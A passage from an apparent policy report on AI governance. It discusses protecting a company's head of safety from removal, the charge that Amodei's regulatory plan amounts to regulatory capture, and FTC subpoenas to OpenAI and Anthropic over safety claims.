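A company can keep someone in a post while taking away their staff, computing power and invitations to meetings. The rule would need to cover those changes too, which would involve the regulator in routine management. An incompetent head of safety could also become hard to replace, which might make the company less safe. The rule also would not have applied to Korbak, Wang or Balesni unless it extended well below the head of safety.

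A lighter version might get much of the benefit. Before removing the head of safety, the company would notify the regulator, give specific written reasons, and let the head of safety speak to the regulator alone. The regulator could not stop the removal, but it could examine any launch the head of safety had just opposed. A government that wanted faster releases might ignore the notice, so it should also go to the company's independent directors.

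#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its biggest companies, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and can afford the lawyers, so new requirements would burden it less than they would a smaller rival. If legislators copied its arrangement with METR, they would also be adopting an auditor that Anthropic chose.

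Amodei is asking for the government to have the power to block training, which it could use against Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed his September call, so the plan is hard to explain as an attempt to harm those competitors. It could still favour all four companies over newcomers, though a revenue or spending threshold would exempt most newcomers, at least until they grow.

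Whether the charge is fair depends on the details of the law. A law that lets companies choose their evaluators, set the scope and approve interviews would mostly make their current practice official. If a regulator made those choices, the companies would lose control, even though they had asked for the law.

### False claims and the Federal Trade Commission

Officials may already be able to act when a company misleads its customers about safety. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded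 testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is a request for evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law.

The commission could use this power to check some claims about independence. If the invented company announced that its safety team had approved the launch, the commission could demand the head of evaluation's message of 21 February and compare it with the announcement. Unlike the Illinois auditor, the commission would not have to wait for a yearly review, although it would first need a reason to investigate.

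The commission would generally have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. It could not object merely because the chief executive had overruled a colleague. The company could avoid the problem by publishing its test scores, stating accurately that the chief executive makes the final decision, and leaving out the head of evaluation's advice.
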